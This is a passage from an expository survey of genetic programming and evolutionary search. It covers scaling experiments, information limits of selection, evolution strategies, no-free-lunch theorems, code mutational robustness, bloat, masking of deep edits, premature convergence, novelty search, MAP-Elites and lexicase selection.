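In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry tested a more typical system, with a population and crossover but no mutation. For each problem size, they looked for the smallest population that succeeded in 30 independent runs and counted the number of programs evaluated. On ORDER, with between 5 and 100 variables, this number grew as a low power of the problem size. Adding leaves that did nothing slowed the search only slightly.

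The other problem, TRAP, reads the tree in the same way but scores the variables in groups of three. A group with all three positive variables earns 1, and a group with u of them, where u is less than three, earns

(1 − δ)(1 − u/2).

If δ is below 1, an incomplete group scores highest when it has no positive variables, so selecting for higher scores moves the search away from the solution. For sizes from 6 to 33, the number of evaluations appeared to grow exponentially.

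Ondas and colleagues print δ = 1 for this experiment, which gives every incomplete group a score of 0. If that isn't a misprint, the test measured the slowdown from many small plateaus, with no misleading slope. Either way, a bit-string algorithm can solve the problem efficiently by completing one group at a time. With δ = 1, no group needs more than three simultaneous flips, so the total time is at most of order n³ log n. The effort grew exponentially when the search used a crossover that ignores which variables belong together and keeps breaking up finished groups. Ondas and colleagues conclude that GP may need to learn these links during the search.

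### Bits per trial

Any search also gains only limited information from each selection. Choosing one of m candidates conveys at most log₂ m bits, because there are only m possible outcomes, so keeping the better of two conveys at most one bit. In the image-classifier experiment by Real and colleagues, each comparison of two networks therefore conveyed at most one bit, however long the networks had taken to train. The measured accuracies contain more information, but selection uses only which was higher.

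Singling out one string among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits, so an algorithm that only accepts or rejects each new string needs about 100 trials at the very least. The 1,400 trials on the smooth slope are not far from this limit. At a valley, almost every trial ends in rejection, and an outcome that was nearly certain beforehand conveys almost nothing. If a trial succeeds with probability p, its outcome conveys on average

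−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For the three-bit valley in a string of 100 bits, that is about nine millionths of a bit.

Gradients provide far more information. If a score depends smoothly on d parameters, computing its gradient gives the slope in all d directions and takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the score. A method without gradients can estimate the slope by making a small random change and measuring how the score responds, but each test measures the slope in only one direction. Multiplying the random change by the measured response gives an estimate that equals the gradient on average, but its squared length is about d times too large. Most of the estimate is noise, so the search has to take steps about d times shorter. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny proved in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) that such methods usually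 need at most about d times as many steps as methods that use the gradient.

With a billion parameters, a factor of d would rule these methods out. Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the parameters of language models with billions of them by a method of this kind. An evolution strategy creates N copies of the model, adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters θ of each copy, and scores the copies. It then computes

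new θ = θ + (α/N) · (z₁ε₁ + … + z_N ε_N),

where zᵢ is the standardised score of copy i and α sets the step size. The update uses all N scores and doesn't just pick a winner, so it extracts more from a generation than selection would. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the same method to train a model's judgment of its own knowledge. The score there depends on the relation between two separate outputs, the model's answer and its statement about that answer, which is awkward for ordinary training by gradients.

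The factor of d is an upper limit, and these results show that it can be far too pessimistic. A likely reason is that a trained model's score responds strongly to changes in relatively few directions, so noise in the others does little harm. The search also starts from a good model that gradient training has already produced. The usual alternative at this stage, reinforcement learning, computes gradients but often gets only a single score for a whole answer, so its signal is poor too.

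An evolution strategy works because a small change to the parameters usually causes a small change in the score, so averaging many weak responses gives a direction in which to move the parameters. GP can't find a direction this way because programs can't change gradually.

### No free lunch

A famous theorem can seem to explain the whole difficulty. David Wolpert and William Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), considered a finite set of candidates X, a finite set of possible scores Y, and search algorithms that never test the same candidate twice. Let D be any sequence of m scores. For any two such algorithms a and b,

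Σ P(D | f, m, a) = Σ P(D | f, m, b),

where the sums run over every function f from X to Y, and P is the probability that the algorithm's first m trials produce the scores in D. Averaged over all possible functions, every algorithm does equally well.

If each of three candidates can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. Whatever order an algorithm tests the candidates in, it finds its first 1 on the first trial for four of the functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. The remaining function gives every candidate a 0.

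The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every search method, including GP, performs the same as random search when averaged over all possible functions. It therefore can't explain why GP struggles, or why one method beats another on a particular problem. Nearly all of those functions are also random tables, in which one candidate's score gives no information about any other's, and nobody needs to solve problems like that.

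Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem doesn't describe an average over GP problems. Its average includes all the functions that give equivalent trees, such as x + 1 and 1 + x, different scores, whereas any task that judges programs by their output gives them the same score. A method that exploits such regularities could beat random search on every real GP task without contradicting the theorem.

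### Climbs that take too long

Search can be slow to reach a local optimum as well as to leave one. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) examines the type of landscape that Ochoa and colleagues mapped, in which each bit's contribution to the score depends on K other bits. It shows that even when K is only 2, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long.

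A second result covers all evolutionary processes, including those with populations, crossover and neutral drift. None can reach a local peak in polynomial time on every landscape with K = 2, assuming that some problems of finding a local optimum have no polynomial-time solution. That assumption is standard but unproven.

A search can also be slow on a landscape with only one peak. Kaznatcheev describes single-peaked landscapes where every point has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than n steps. A search that picks its uphill steps at random still takes time exponential in the cube root of n, because it keeps taking much longer paths.

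*All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) shows that climbs can be exponentially long even when the bits interact very little. If the interactions form a tree, no climb on d bits takes more than d(d + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 bits. But the paper constructs landscapes with only slightly more complicated interactions in which every climb from a certain starting point is exponentially long. These climbs are long because they are restricted to single uphill steps. An algorithm that works through the bits in sequence, considering at most four at once, can find the best string efficiently.

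On such a landscape, a search is slow but not stuck. In the later paper *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev argues that evolution can therefore keep improving indefinitely on a finite landscape, and that the advantage of the best nearby mutants must then shrink slowly, as a power law.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that the landscapes of useful programs resemble them. Many GP problems can't have climbs this long, because every uphill step must raise the score and their scores take few values. The Santa Fe ant can eat at most 89 pellets, so its score can rise no more than 89 times. An exponentially long climb needs exponentially many different scores. A numerical error measured to many decimal places could take that many values, but a count of a few hundred passed tests could not. When the score is such a count, nearly all of a long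 run passes without an improvement.

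## Why most random edits to a program do nothing or break it

How often a search finds an improvement depends on what a typical edit does to a program's behaviour, meaning the list of its outputs on the test cases. Gradual improvement works best when the way programs are represented has high locality, which means that two programs one edit apart usually behave similarly.

Ordinary code has low locality. This Python function computes an average:

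```
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total = total + x
    return total / len(xs)
```

For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, it returns 5. Six small edits have very different effects:

| Edit | Result for 2, 4 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Write x + total instead of total + x | 5 |
| Start the total at 1 | 5.33 |
| Change the plus sign to a minus sign | −5 |
| Change the plus sign to a multiplication sign | 0 |
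| Move the last line into the loop | 0.67 |
| Delete the line that sets the total to 0 | The program crashes |

With the multiplication sign, the function returns 0 whatever the numbers are, so its score doesn't show that it is one symbol away from a correct program. A large edit can also leave the behaviour unchanged. For example, replacing the working function's whole body with sum(xs) / len(xs) gives the same answers.

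### How many edits are neutral, harmful or helpful

Random changes to a program's text would nearly always break the rules of the programming language. GP avoids this by editing whole branches or instructions. Langdon (2023), in *Jaws 30*, notes that mutated code often runs if it compiles.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured what such edits do to 22 human-written programs, from short sorting routines to a web server. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements or machine instructions. They edited only code that the tests ran, since changes to unused code would have inflated the share that passed. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests, and the share was at least 21.2% for every program.

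Weak tests explain only some of the neutral edits. In the sorting programs, whose tests exercised every instruction, 26.7% of edits were neutral, compared with 43.7% in the larger systems, whose tests covered much less. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 neutral edits to a bubble sort by hand, and all 35 versions sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, ten changed internal values without affecting the result, and six did redundant work.

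Most of the harmful edits to the bubble sort didn't crash it. When the only test was whether the program compiled and ran to the end, 84.8% of the edited versions passed. Just over a quarter passed the proper tests, so more than half of all the edits produced a program that ran but gave the wrong output.

Helpful edits are much rarer. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 edited versions of each program that passed the existing tests. They then ran extra tests that exposed the bugs. Of the 55,000 versions, 207 fixed a bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Only about a third of random edits pass the existing tests, so roughly one random edit in 750 fixed a bug.

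Even that rate was measured under favourable conditions. The programs already worked, each had five separate bugs that an edit could fix, and the code needed for a repair often existed elsewhere in the same program. No version repaired a call to the wrong function, because that required copying the right call, with the right parameters, from somewhere else. An editor that understands the code, such as a programmer or perhaps a language model, could make that repair deliberately.

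Neutral edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues made 250 of them in a row to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, and it still passed its tests. The share of edits that were neutral rose as they went, even when they kept the program from growing. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* describes later work by the same group in which several neutral edits combined to make a program pass an additional test. Neutral drift can therefore lead to improvements in ordinary software too.

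### Do programs contain building blocks?

Crossover might do better than random editing because the code it inserts has already survived selection. John Holland developed the theory behind this idea in 1975 for strings of bits. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*\*0, in which the stars can be either bit. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives a version of Holland's schema theorem:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H, t)/f̄(t) · (1 − p_c · d(H)/(ℓ − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o(H).

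Here m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match schema H, f(H, t) is their average score, and f̄(t) is the average score of all strings in that generation. ℓ is the string length, d(H) is the distance between the schema's first and last fixed bits, and o(H) is the number of fixed bits. p_c and p_m are the probabilities of crossover and mutation. The last two factors account for the chance that crossover or mutation destroys the schema.

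Suppose a schema in a 100-bit string has fitness 20% above average, crossover has probability 0.9, and mutation is negligible. If the schema's first and last fixed bits are five places apart, the schema theorem implies that the average number of copies in the next generation is at least 1.2 × 0.955 = 1.15 times the current number. If those bits are at opposite ends of the string, every crossover point lies between them, and the lower bound drops to 0.12 times the current number.

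Short patterns with few fixed bits and above-average scores are called building blocks. According to the building-block hypothesis, a good genetic algorithm works by combining them into better solutions. The theorem gives only a lower limit on how many copies of a pattern survive into the next generation, so it doesn't prove this hypothesis. The limit accounts for the copies crossover destroys but leaves out those it creates. A schema's average score also changes as the population changes, so the 15% growth need not continue. Riccardo Poli and others later derived exact versions of the theorem that include the creation of patterns, and extended them to program trees.

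In 1998, Poli and Langdon tested the idea that building blocks drive the search by recording every schema in a GP population. They defined a schema as a tree of fixed size and shape in which some nodes could hold any symbol. If the idea were right, schemata with above-average fitness should multiply roughly exponentially. White reports that the number of copies rose and fell instead. Crossover broke up many schemata early in the run and fewer as the population converged. Poli and Langdon suggested that chance fluctuations in a small population might be responsible, and that it might be better to count together pieces of code that do the same job in different forms. The prediction of exponential growth failed, but useful code could still have been spreading in forms that their count treated as different.

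Angeline (1997), in *Subtree Crossover*, tested whether the code that crossover inserts has to come from the population. Headless chicken crossover replaces one of the two parents with a new random program, so the code inserted from it has not survived selection. Two forms of this method did as well as standard crossover or better. On the problems Angeline tried, standard crossover therefore seemed to work as a large random mutation, with the population supplying no useful parts. Poli and McPhee (2000), in *Exact GP Schema Theory for Headless Chicken Crossover and Subtree Mutation*, later derived an exact schema theory for random replacement too, so the existence of a schema theorem is no evidence that a search succeeds by combining good parts.

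Crossover's value may depend on how the search uses it. Bhattacharya and Nath (2001) report in *Genetic Programming: A Review of Some Concerns* that crossover is more efficient with large populations and short runs, while mutation is more efficient with small populations and long runs. A large, varied population has more parts worth exchanging. Poli and Langdon devised a crossover that exchanges code only between matching positions in two trees, and it became much less disruptive than standard crossover as a run progressed.

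There is some evidence that good programs share useful parts. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a number in a list, then compared independent solutions by what their pieces of code did. They found groups of pieces that did similar things. But this doesn't show that crossover assembled the programs from such pieces, since independent solutions to the same task may need similar steps.

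Crossover can help genetic programming, but mutation alone is often enough. *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2018) tested a mutation that adds and deletes instructions throughout a program at fairly high rates. It equalled or beat every alternative tested on a range of programming tasks. Cartesian genetic programming also often uses no crossover (Husa and Kalkreuth, 2018).

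### Bloat

Evolved programs tend to grow without a matching gain in score, a tendency called bloat. Wolfson and colleagues, for example, simplified one evolved search program by hand from 50 nodes to 14. Researchers have offered three main explanations for bloat.

The first is that inactive code protects a program's descendants. If only A of a program's N nodes affect its output, a random crossover point falls in the active part with probability A/N. White gives a formula for the resulting effective fitness:

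effective fitness = f · (1 − p_c · (A/N) · p_d),

where f is the program's ordinary score and p_d is the probability that a crossover in the active part lowers it. Take p_c = 0.9 and p_d = 0.8. A program with 20 nodes, all active, has an effective fitness of 0.28f. If the same program carries 180 inactive nodes, the figure is 0.93f, so it leaves over three times as many undamaged descendants.

The second explanation is removal bias. Inactive code tends to lie in small branches near the leaves, so removing a small branch is less likely to do harm than removing a large one. The replacement branch can be any size, so children that keep their parent's score gain more code than they lose, on average.

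The third is that long programs with a given score far outnumber short ones, as Langdon and Poli's samples of random trees imply. A search that drifts among programs with equal scores therefore tends to move towards longer ones.

*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) provides evidence for the first two. The task was a six-input multiplexer, in which two inputs determine which of the other four becomes the output. In one run, Langdon examined the 6,695 children that scored worse than their two perfect parents. About half had lost code and 30% had gained it, as removal bias predicts. Parent size had a much larger effect. Of the parents that supplied these children's root nodes, 90% were smaller than the population average, so large programs were much better protected.

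All three explanations depend on selection. Langdon and Poli found that programs didn't bloat when parents were chosen at random, although Bhattacharya and Nath question how far this generalises.

Bloat makes every trial slower. Bhattacharya and Nath report that tree depth grows by about one level per generation, and that size grows roughly as the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 2. Evaluation time is roughly proportional to size, so doubling the number of generations multiplies a run's total evaluation time by 4.6 to 8. Bloat also uses up memory, and a growing share of edits falls on code that does nothing.

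The usual remedies are a limit on size or depth, a score penalty for each extra node, and operators that control how much code they add. Each has drawbacks. Bhattacharya and Nath warn that a depth limit can reduce variety near the root and make the population converge too early. Wolfson and colleagues set a depth limit but avoided size penalties, partly because other researchers had reported harmful effects from them.

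### How nesting hides a change

Even active code can be hard to improve if it lies deep in a program. An edit can affect the score only if its effect passes through every operation between it and the output, and most operations discard information. The sums 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so replacing one with the other changes nothing in later steps that use only the sum. Multiplying by zero hides any change in the other number. Langdon uses the term "failed disruption propagation" for when an edit changes an intermediate value but the change disappears before it reaches the output.

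*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measured how often changing a value inside a program changes its output. It tested ten evolved trees, with 771 to 131,159 nodes, that computed Fibonacci numbers or came close. Langdon replaced the value at each node with a random integer, one node at a time, on each of 20 test cases. The output stayed the same in 99.7% of these 9.7 million trials. Adding 1 to the value instead had much the same effect, so large changes disappeared about as often as small ones.

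The share of disruptions that survived fell exponentially with the number of levels they had to cross, dropping about 100-fold every 14 to 23 levels. Some disruptions stopped at the same place on all test cases. About 20% of these stopped at a multiplication by zero, and the rest stopped at an operation that looks up an earlier result and returns a default value if the request is invalid.

Langdon (2022), in *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, found similar masking in random polynomials with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications, which suggests that the masking doesn't depend on the 1,000 generations of evolution these trees had gone through. Changes deep in the polynomials seldom affected the score, even with 1,501 test cases. The calculations used 32-bit numbers, whose rounding can erase small differences. In related work, Langdon found that about 100 arithmetic operations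 are enough, on average, to erase a change's effect on a test case.

Ordinary software is usually less deeply nested. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon reports that more than 53% of mutated programs compiled and gave identical output, but only about 10% showed failed disruption propagation, in which a mutation alters the program's internal state but the change disappears before it reaches the output. This masking therefore accounts for only a minority of the neutral edits, but it hid almost all changes made more than 30 function calls deep.

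The one practical benefit of masking is faster evaluation. A computer can evaluate a child from the edited point upwards and stop once its values match the parent's, since the rest of the calculation must then be the same. In the Fibonacci runs, this reduced the work by a factor of 27 to 41. But it only speeds up useless trials, and selection still can't act on an edit whose effect never reaches the output.

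*Evolving Open Complexity* (2021) therefore proposes building large evolved systems from many shallow programs side by side, so that most edits are within 10 to 100 levels of the outside world. The programs would communicate through shared memory or other direct links that lose little information. More edits would then affect measured fitness, though they can still be harmful.

### What happens in very long runs

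Langdon has run GP far longer than usual, inspired by Richard Lenski's experiment in which bacteria kept adapting for tens of thousands of generations. Some of the runs ended when a program reached a preset size limit, and others when the computer ran out of memory. The table gives the longest run and the largest program from each set of experiments:

| Task | Longest run, in generations | Largest program |
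|---|---|---|
| Six-input multiplexer (2017) | 100,000 | 115 million nodes |
| Polynomial of degree six (2019) | 1,000,000 | nearly 400 million nodes |
| Polynomial of degree six (2022) | 1,000,000 | over 2 billion instructions |
| Chaotic time series, linear GP (2026) | 100,000 | 4 million instructions |

In the multiplexer runs with a population of 500, GP usually found a perfect program early and then added useless code around it. In one run, a perfect program at generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the programs ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but nearly all their active code occupied the same few hundred positions around the root.

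Langdon argues that this growth should eventually limit itself. If each of M programs has N nodes, C of them in an active core, then about M·C/N crossovers per generation land in a core. Once N is well above M·C, whole generations pass in which every child has the same score as its parent. Selection then no longer favors larger programs, and their average size drifts up and down. For a population of 500 and a core of 497 nodes, the balance point, N = M·C, is about 250,000 nodes.

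For a population of 50, Langdon expected from his formula that tree size would reach a limit near 25,000 nodes. The median of the average sizes was 42,507, but every run produced at least one tree of 3.6 million nodes or more. The formula gives a rough centre for the fluctuations in tree size, not a maximum.

The multiplexer has only 65 possible scores, so it leaves little room for late improvements. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, instead evolved approximations to x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x², where the error can shrink in tiny steps. In runs with 4,000 programs, the best error fell between 389 and 3,583 times within 10,000 generations. In one run with 500 programs, the last improvement came at generation 108,763, less than 3,000 generations before a program reached the size limit and ended the run.

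Small populations did much worse. Four of the eleven runs with 48 programs reached a million generations, but none made more than 11 improvements. In one of them, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.077 for every input. The population had already found programs that came close to the target at more points, but selection eliminated them because their average error was higher.

Langdon and Banzhaf leave open whether bloat must eventually stop all improvement on tasks with continuous scores. Their longer account, *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (2022), reports continued improvement but concludes that depth limits it, because deeply nested expressions lose information.

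The newest runs complicate this explanation. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) typically found hundreds of improvements late in runs of 100,000 generations. The long programs were again hard to disrupt, yet almost none of their instructions lost information, and most moved it between registers. A program can therefore resist change without losing information at every step or being a deep chain of operations.

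### A search with no local optima

Geometric semantic GP shows what happens when edits do have high locality. Alberto Moraglio, Krzysztof Krawiec and Colin Johnson introduced it in 2012. Its operators control how a program's outputs change, whatever its code looks like. For programs that return numbers, they are:

crossover: r·P₁ + (1 − r)·P₂

mutation: P + s·(R₁ − R₂).

P, P₁ and P₂ are existing programs, R₁ and R₂ are new random ones, r is a number between 0 and 1, and s is a small step size. Crossover produces a program whose outputs lie between those of its parents and whose squared error is never higher than that of the worse parent. Mutation adds a small correction at the root, where no later operation can mask it.

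Let e be the list of the program's remaining errors on the training cases (target minus output) and u the list of differences between the outputs of R₁ and R₂. After a mutation, the squared error is

|e|² − 2s(e·u) + s²|u|².

If e·u is positive, a small enough step reduces the error. R₁ and R₂ come from the same random process, so u and −u are equally likely. Therefore, excluding cases where e·u is zero, half of all mutations reduce the error if the step is small enough. As long as the random programs differ in enough ways, there are no local optima on the training data.

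Such a search can still be slow. If u points in a random direction among m training cases, even a step of the best size removes only about 1/m of the squared error on average. With 1,000 cases, halving the squared error takes about 700 such steps.

The more serious problem is program size. Each mutation adds two random programs. Crossover includes both parents in full, so average size at least doubles with each generation. Programs that start at 50 nodes grow to about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ nodes after 50 such generations. A computer can avoid evaluating them in full by storing each parent's outputs and combining those, but anyone who wants to use or understand the final program still has to deal with its size.

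Geometric semantic GP shows that the right operators can remove local optima from the task of fitting a set of training cases. But the result is essentially a weighted sum of random programs, and ordinary regression could find good weights for such a sum without evolution. Finding a compact program that captures the rule behind the examples is harder, because a program can match every training case and still be wrong on new ones. For example, 19 exclusive-or operations compute the parity of 20 inputs, whereas geometric semantic GP corrects one input combination at a time.

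## Loss of variety and misleading scores

An evolutionary search can develop several promising programs at once and combine them through crossover, but only while the members of its population differ. Selection steadily reduces those differences. Premature convergence occurs when the population becomes nearly uniform before the search has found a good solution.

### How one program takes over

The usual measure of this process is the takeover time. The computer scientist Günter Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds of selection, without crossover or mutation, for a single copy of the best program to multiply until its copies fill the population. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb used takeover time to compare ways of choosing parents.

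For tournaments of size s, the takeover time is easy to work out. A program other than the best wins only if none of the s programs drawn is a copy of the best. If these other programs make up a share u of the population, their average share in the next generation is therefore uˢ. In a population of N, their share after t generations is about

(1 − 1/N)^(sᵗ).

At first, copies of the best program multiply by about s, the tournament size, in each generation, so they make up much of the population after roughly log N / log s generations, where N is the population size. The remaining rivals then disappear quickly. With 1,000 programs and tournaments of seven, the number of copies grows from 1 to 7, 48, 290, 909 and then 1,000 in five generations. Takeover of a population of a million takes only nine. Tournaments of two slow the process, but 1,000 programs still converge in about 13 generations.

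Takeover is slower in real runs because crossover and mutation damage many of the copies. In Langdon's long multiplexer runs, the share of programs with the top score still rose quickly towards 100%. When only one program in a population of 500 scored worse than the rest, the score affected about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that chose the next parents. Those runs had already solved their task, but a population can also reach this state when its top score is mediocre.

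Crossover then has few differences to combine. Crossing two identical bit strings reproduces them. GP crossover can make a new tree from two identical ones, since it cuts them in different places, but it only rearranges code already in the population. The exclusive-or program described earlier came from crossing x NAND y with a lower-scoring program that contained x OR y. Once copies of x NAND y have replaced that program, only mutation can bring OR back, and standard GP uses mutation for about 1% of children.

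Weaker selection preserves variety but slows the search. Legg, Hutter and Kumar describe this trade-off in *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection* and test a method that favours programs whose scores are rare in the population, whether high or low.

### Islands and grids

Dividing the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs, also delays takeover. Suppose ten islands of 100 programs form a ring, and each sends a copy of its best program to both neighbours every 20 generations. With tournaments of seven, a new best program takes over its own island in about four generations, but reaching the farthest island takes five migrations, or 100 generations.

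Islands require no extra trials per generation, but for much of those 100 generations, most islands use their trials on programs worse than the new one. Those trials are wasted if the new program leads to the solution and useful if it leads to a dead end.

A grid works similarly, with each program competing only against its neighbours. *From Cells to Islands* (2008) measured takeover on a 32 by 32 grid and found that it took longer when selection favoured neighbours in some directions over others.

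### Deception

Keeping more programs helps little if the wrong ones score higher. A score is deceptive when improving it leads the search away from the best solution. Suppose a string of 20 bits scores one point for each 0, except that the string of all 1s scores 21. From almost any starting point, every improvement changes a 1 to a 0 and moves the search further from the best string.

A landscape can have local optima without being deceptive. If it generally rises towards the best solution, with small bumps on the way, a larger mutation will often help the search escape a local optimum. On a plateau, the score doesn't guide the search. On a deceptive landscape, following the score can be worse than ignoring it, and restarts rarely help. In the example, nearly every new run ends at the string of twenty 0s.

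Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. This looser definition also includes problems with plateaus or very rare solutions, so calling a problem deceptive in this sense doesn't explain why it is hard.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tested deception with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that showed the direction of the goal. Evolution changed the networks' weights and gradually added nodes and connections. Robots that finished closer to the goal got a higher ordinary score. Dead ends ran towards the goal, so a robot could score well by driving into one, but to reach the goal it had to go around them through places with lower scores.

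Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already seen. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as its final position x. Its score was the average distance from x to the k nearest final positions, μ₁ to μ_k, of other robots in the population and in an archive of earlier unusual ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)).

They compared this with the ordinary score and with random scores, which make selection random:

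| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

Novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to solve the medium maze, while search guided by the ordinary score needed 56,334. On the hard maze, search guided by the ordinary score did no better than chance.

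An enclosed maze has a limited number of places where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps reaching new ones is likely to reach the goal. Without the two outer walls, a robot could count as novel just by driving off in a slightly different direction, and novelty search lost its clear advantage.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) cites Cuccu and Gomez, Mouret, and Gomes and colleagues for the finding that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task.

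Novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze consistently when Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by 200 positions along its path. They suggest that starting with simple networks helped, because chaotic behaviour generally requires a more complex network. Novelty search can therefore work with a long description of behaviour, but it has trouble when it can keep finding new behaviour without learning anything useful.

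The number of possible behaviours is a serious problem when searching for programs by novelty alone. Programs with six Boolean inputs and one Boolean output can behave in 2⁶⁴ ways (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), and rewarding novelty makes a search little more likely to try parity before the others. Researchers therefore often combine novelty with the ordinary score. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) lists several ways to do this, such as adding the two, treating them as separate objectives, or searching for novelty first and high scores afterwards.

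### Archives of different solutions

Quality-diversity methods look for the best solution of each kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a few features of behaviour or design and divides their values into cells. For a maze robot, each cell could be a square of the floor where the robot might finish. In each trial, the computer picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate stored there, and measures the child's score and features. The child takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

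A low-scoring candidate can survive in this archive because it competes only with candidates that have similar features, so no single candidate can take over. But the search has to divide its trials among many cells. With ten divisions per feature, two features give 100 cells, and a run of 100,000 trials can use each cell's candidate as a parent about 1,000 times. Six features give a million cells, and the same run could fill at most 10% of them. The user also has to guess which features matter.

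### What a total score hides

Adding up a program's errors across all tests can hide the fact that it has solved part of the task, as in this made-up example:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total error | Chance of selection by lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 3/8 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 3/8 |

Programs B and C each solve half of the tests. Program A solves none, but it beats them in any tournament because it has the lowest total error.

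Lexicase selection compares programs one test at a time instead of adding up their errors across all tests. *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2014) describes the method in detail. For each parent it chooses, the computer puts the tests in a new random order. It keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first test, then the best of those on the second test, and so on until one program remains. If several remain after the last test, it picks one at random.

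In the example, the computer chooses B if test 1 comes first, C if test 3 does, and A if test 4 does. If test 2 comes first, B and C both remain, and the choice depends on whether test 1 or test 3 comes next. Specialists like B and C therefore have children, and later changes may combine their abilities.

On one circuit-design task, lexicase succeeded in all 100 runs while tournaments never did. *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2020) tested whether specialists explain such results by removing the programs with the worst total errors before selection. Removing more programs reduced the number of solutions lexicase found on all eight tasks, but significantly affected tournaments on only two. In an earlier run, one parent had produced 45 correct programs in a single generation, and that parent's own parent had nearly the worst total error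 in its generation. With a more effective mutation method, however, specialists mattered on only five of the eight tasks.

Lexicase needs no extra trials, but it takes longer to choose parents. With P programs and T tests, it needs up to about P²T comparisons per generation, whereas tournaments need about PT steps. In the circuit task, with 5,000 programs, a lexicase generation took over six times as long as one in the slowest tournament runs. But running the programs usually takes more time than selection does, as *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) points out.

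A population can also hold only a limited number of specialists. In *An Exploration of Exploration*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021) built a landscape with many uphill paths of equal slope but different lengths, so a search has to follow a path to find where it ends. Lexicase explored this landscape better than tournaments did and came close to the best solution when there were few paths, but its results gradually worsened as the number of paths grew. In *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) found that, with a fixed number of trials, larger populations keep more specialists, while smaller ones are better at improving the programs they have. They also found that many redundant tests can hinder lexicase.

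### Fewer tests per program

Down-sampling reduces the computation needed for each trial by running programs on a new random sample of the tests in each generation. In *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* (Helmuth and Spector, 2021), a standard run with 100 tests, 1,000 programs and 300 generations used 30 million program executions. With a quarter of the tests, the same number of executions allowed 1,200 generations, and the success rate rose on 10 of 12 tasks.

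Helmuth and Spector concluded that sampling the tests helps mainly because it lets the search examine more programs, even though each gets a less thorough test. Larger populations helped about as much as extra generations, so long lines of descent weren't essential. Their experiments also counted against two other explanations, that changing the tests helps programs adapt and that sampling keeps programs from fitting the training tests too closely.

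Sampling can also destroy variety. A specialist loses its protection in any generation whose sample leaves out the tests it is good at. If only one program passes every test in the sample, it becomes the parent of the entire next generation, even if it fails tests outside the sample. In the landscape of many paths, down-sampling made lexicase explore less well. The loss was smaller when Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria divided both programs and tests into groups, so that every test remained in use. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes another remedy, which is to fill the sample with tests that are distinct from one another.

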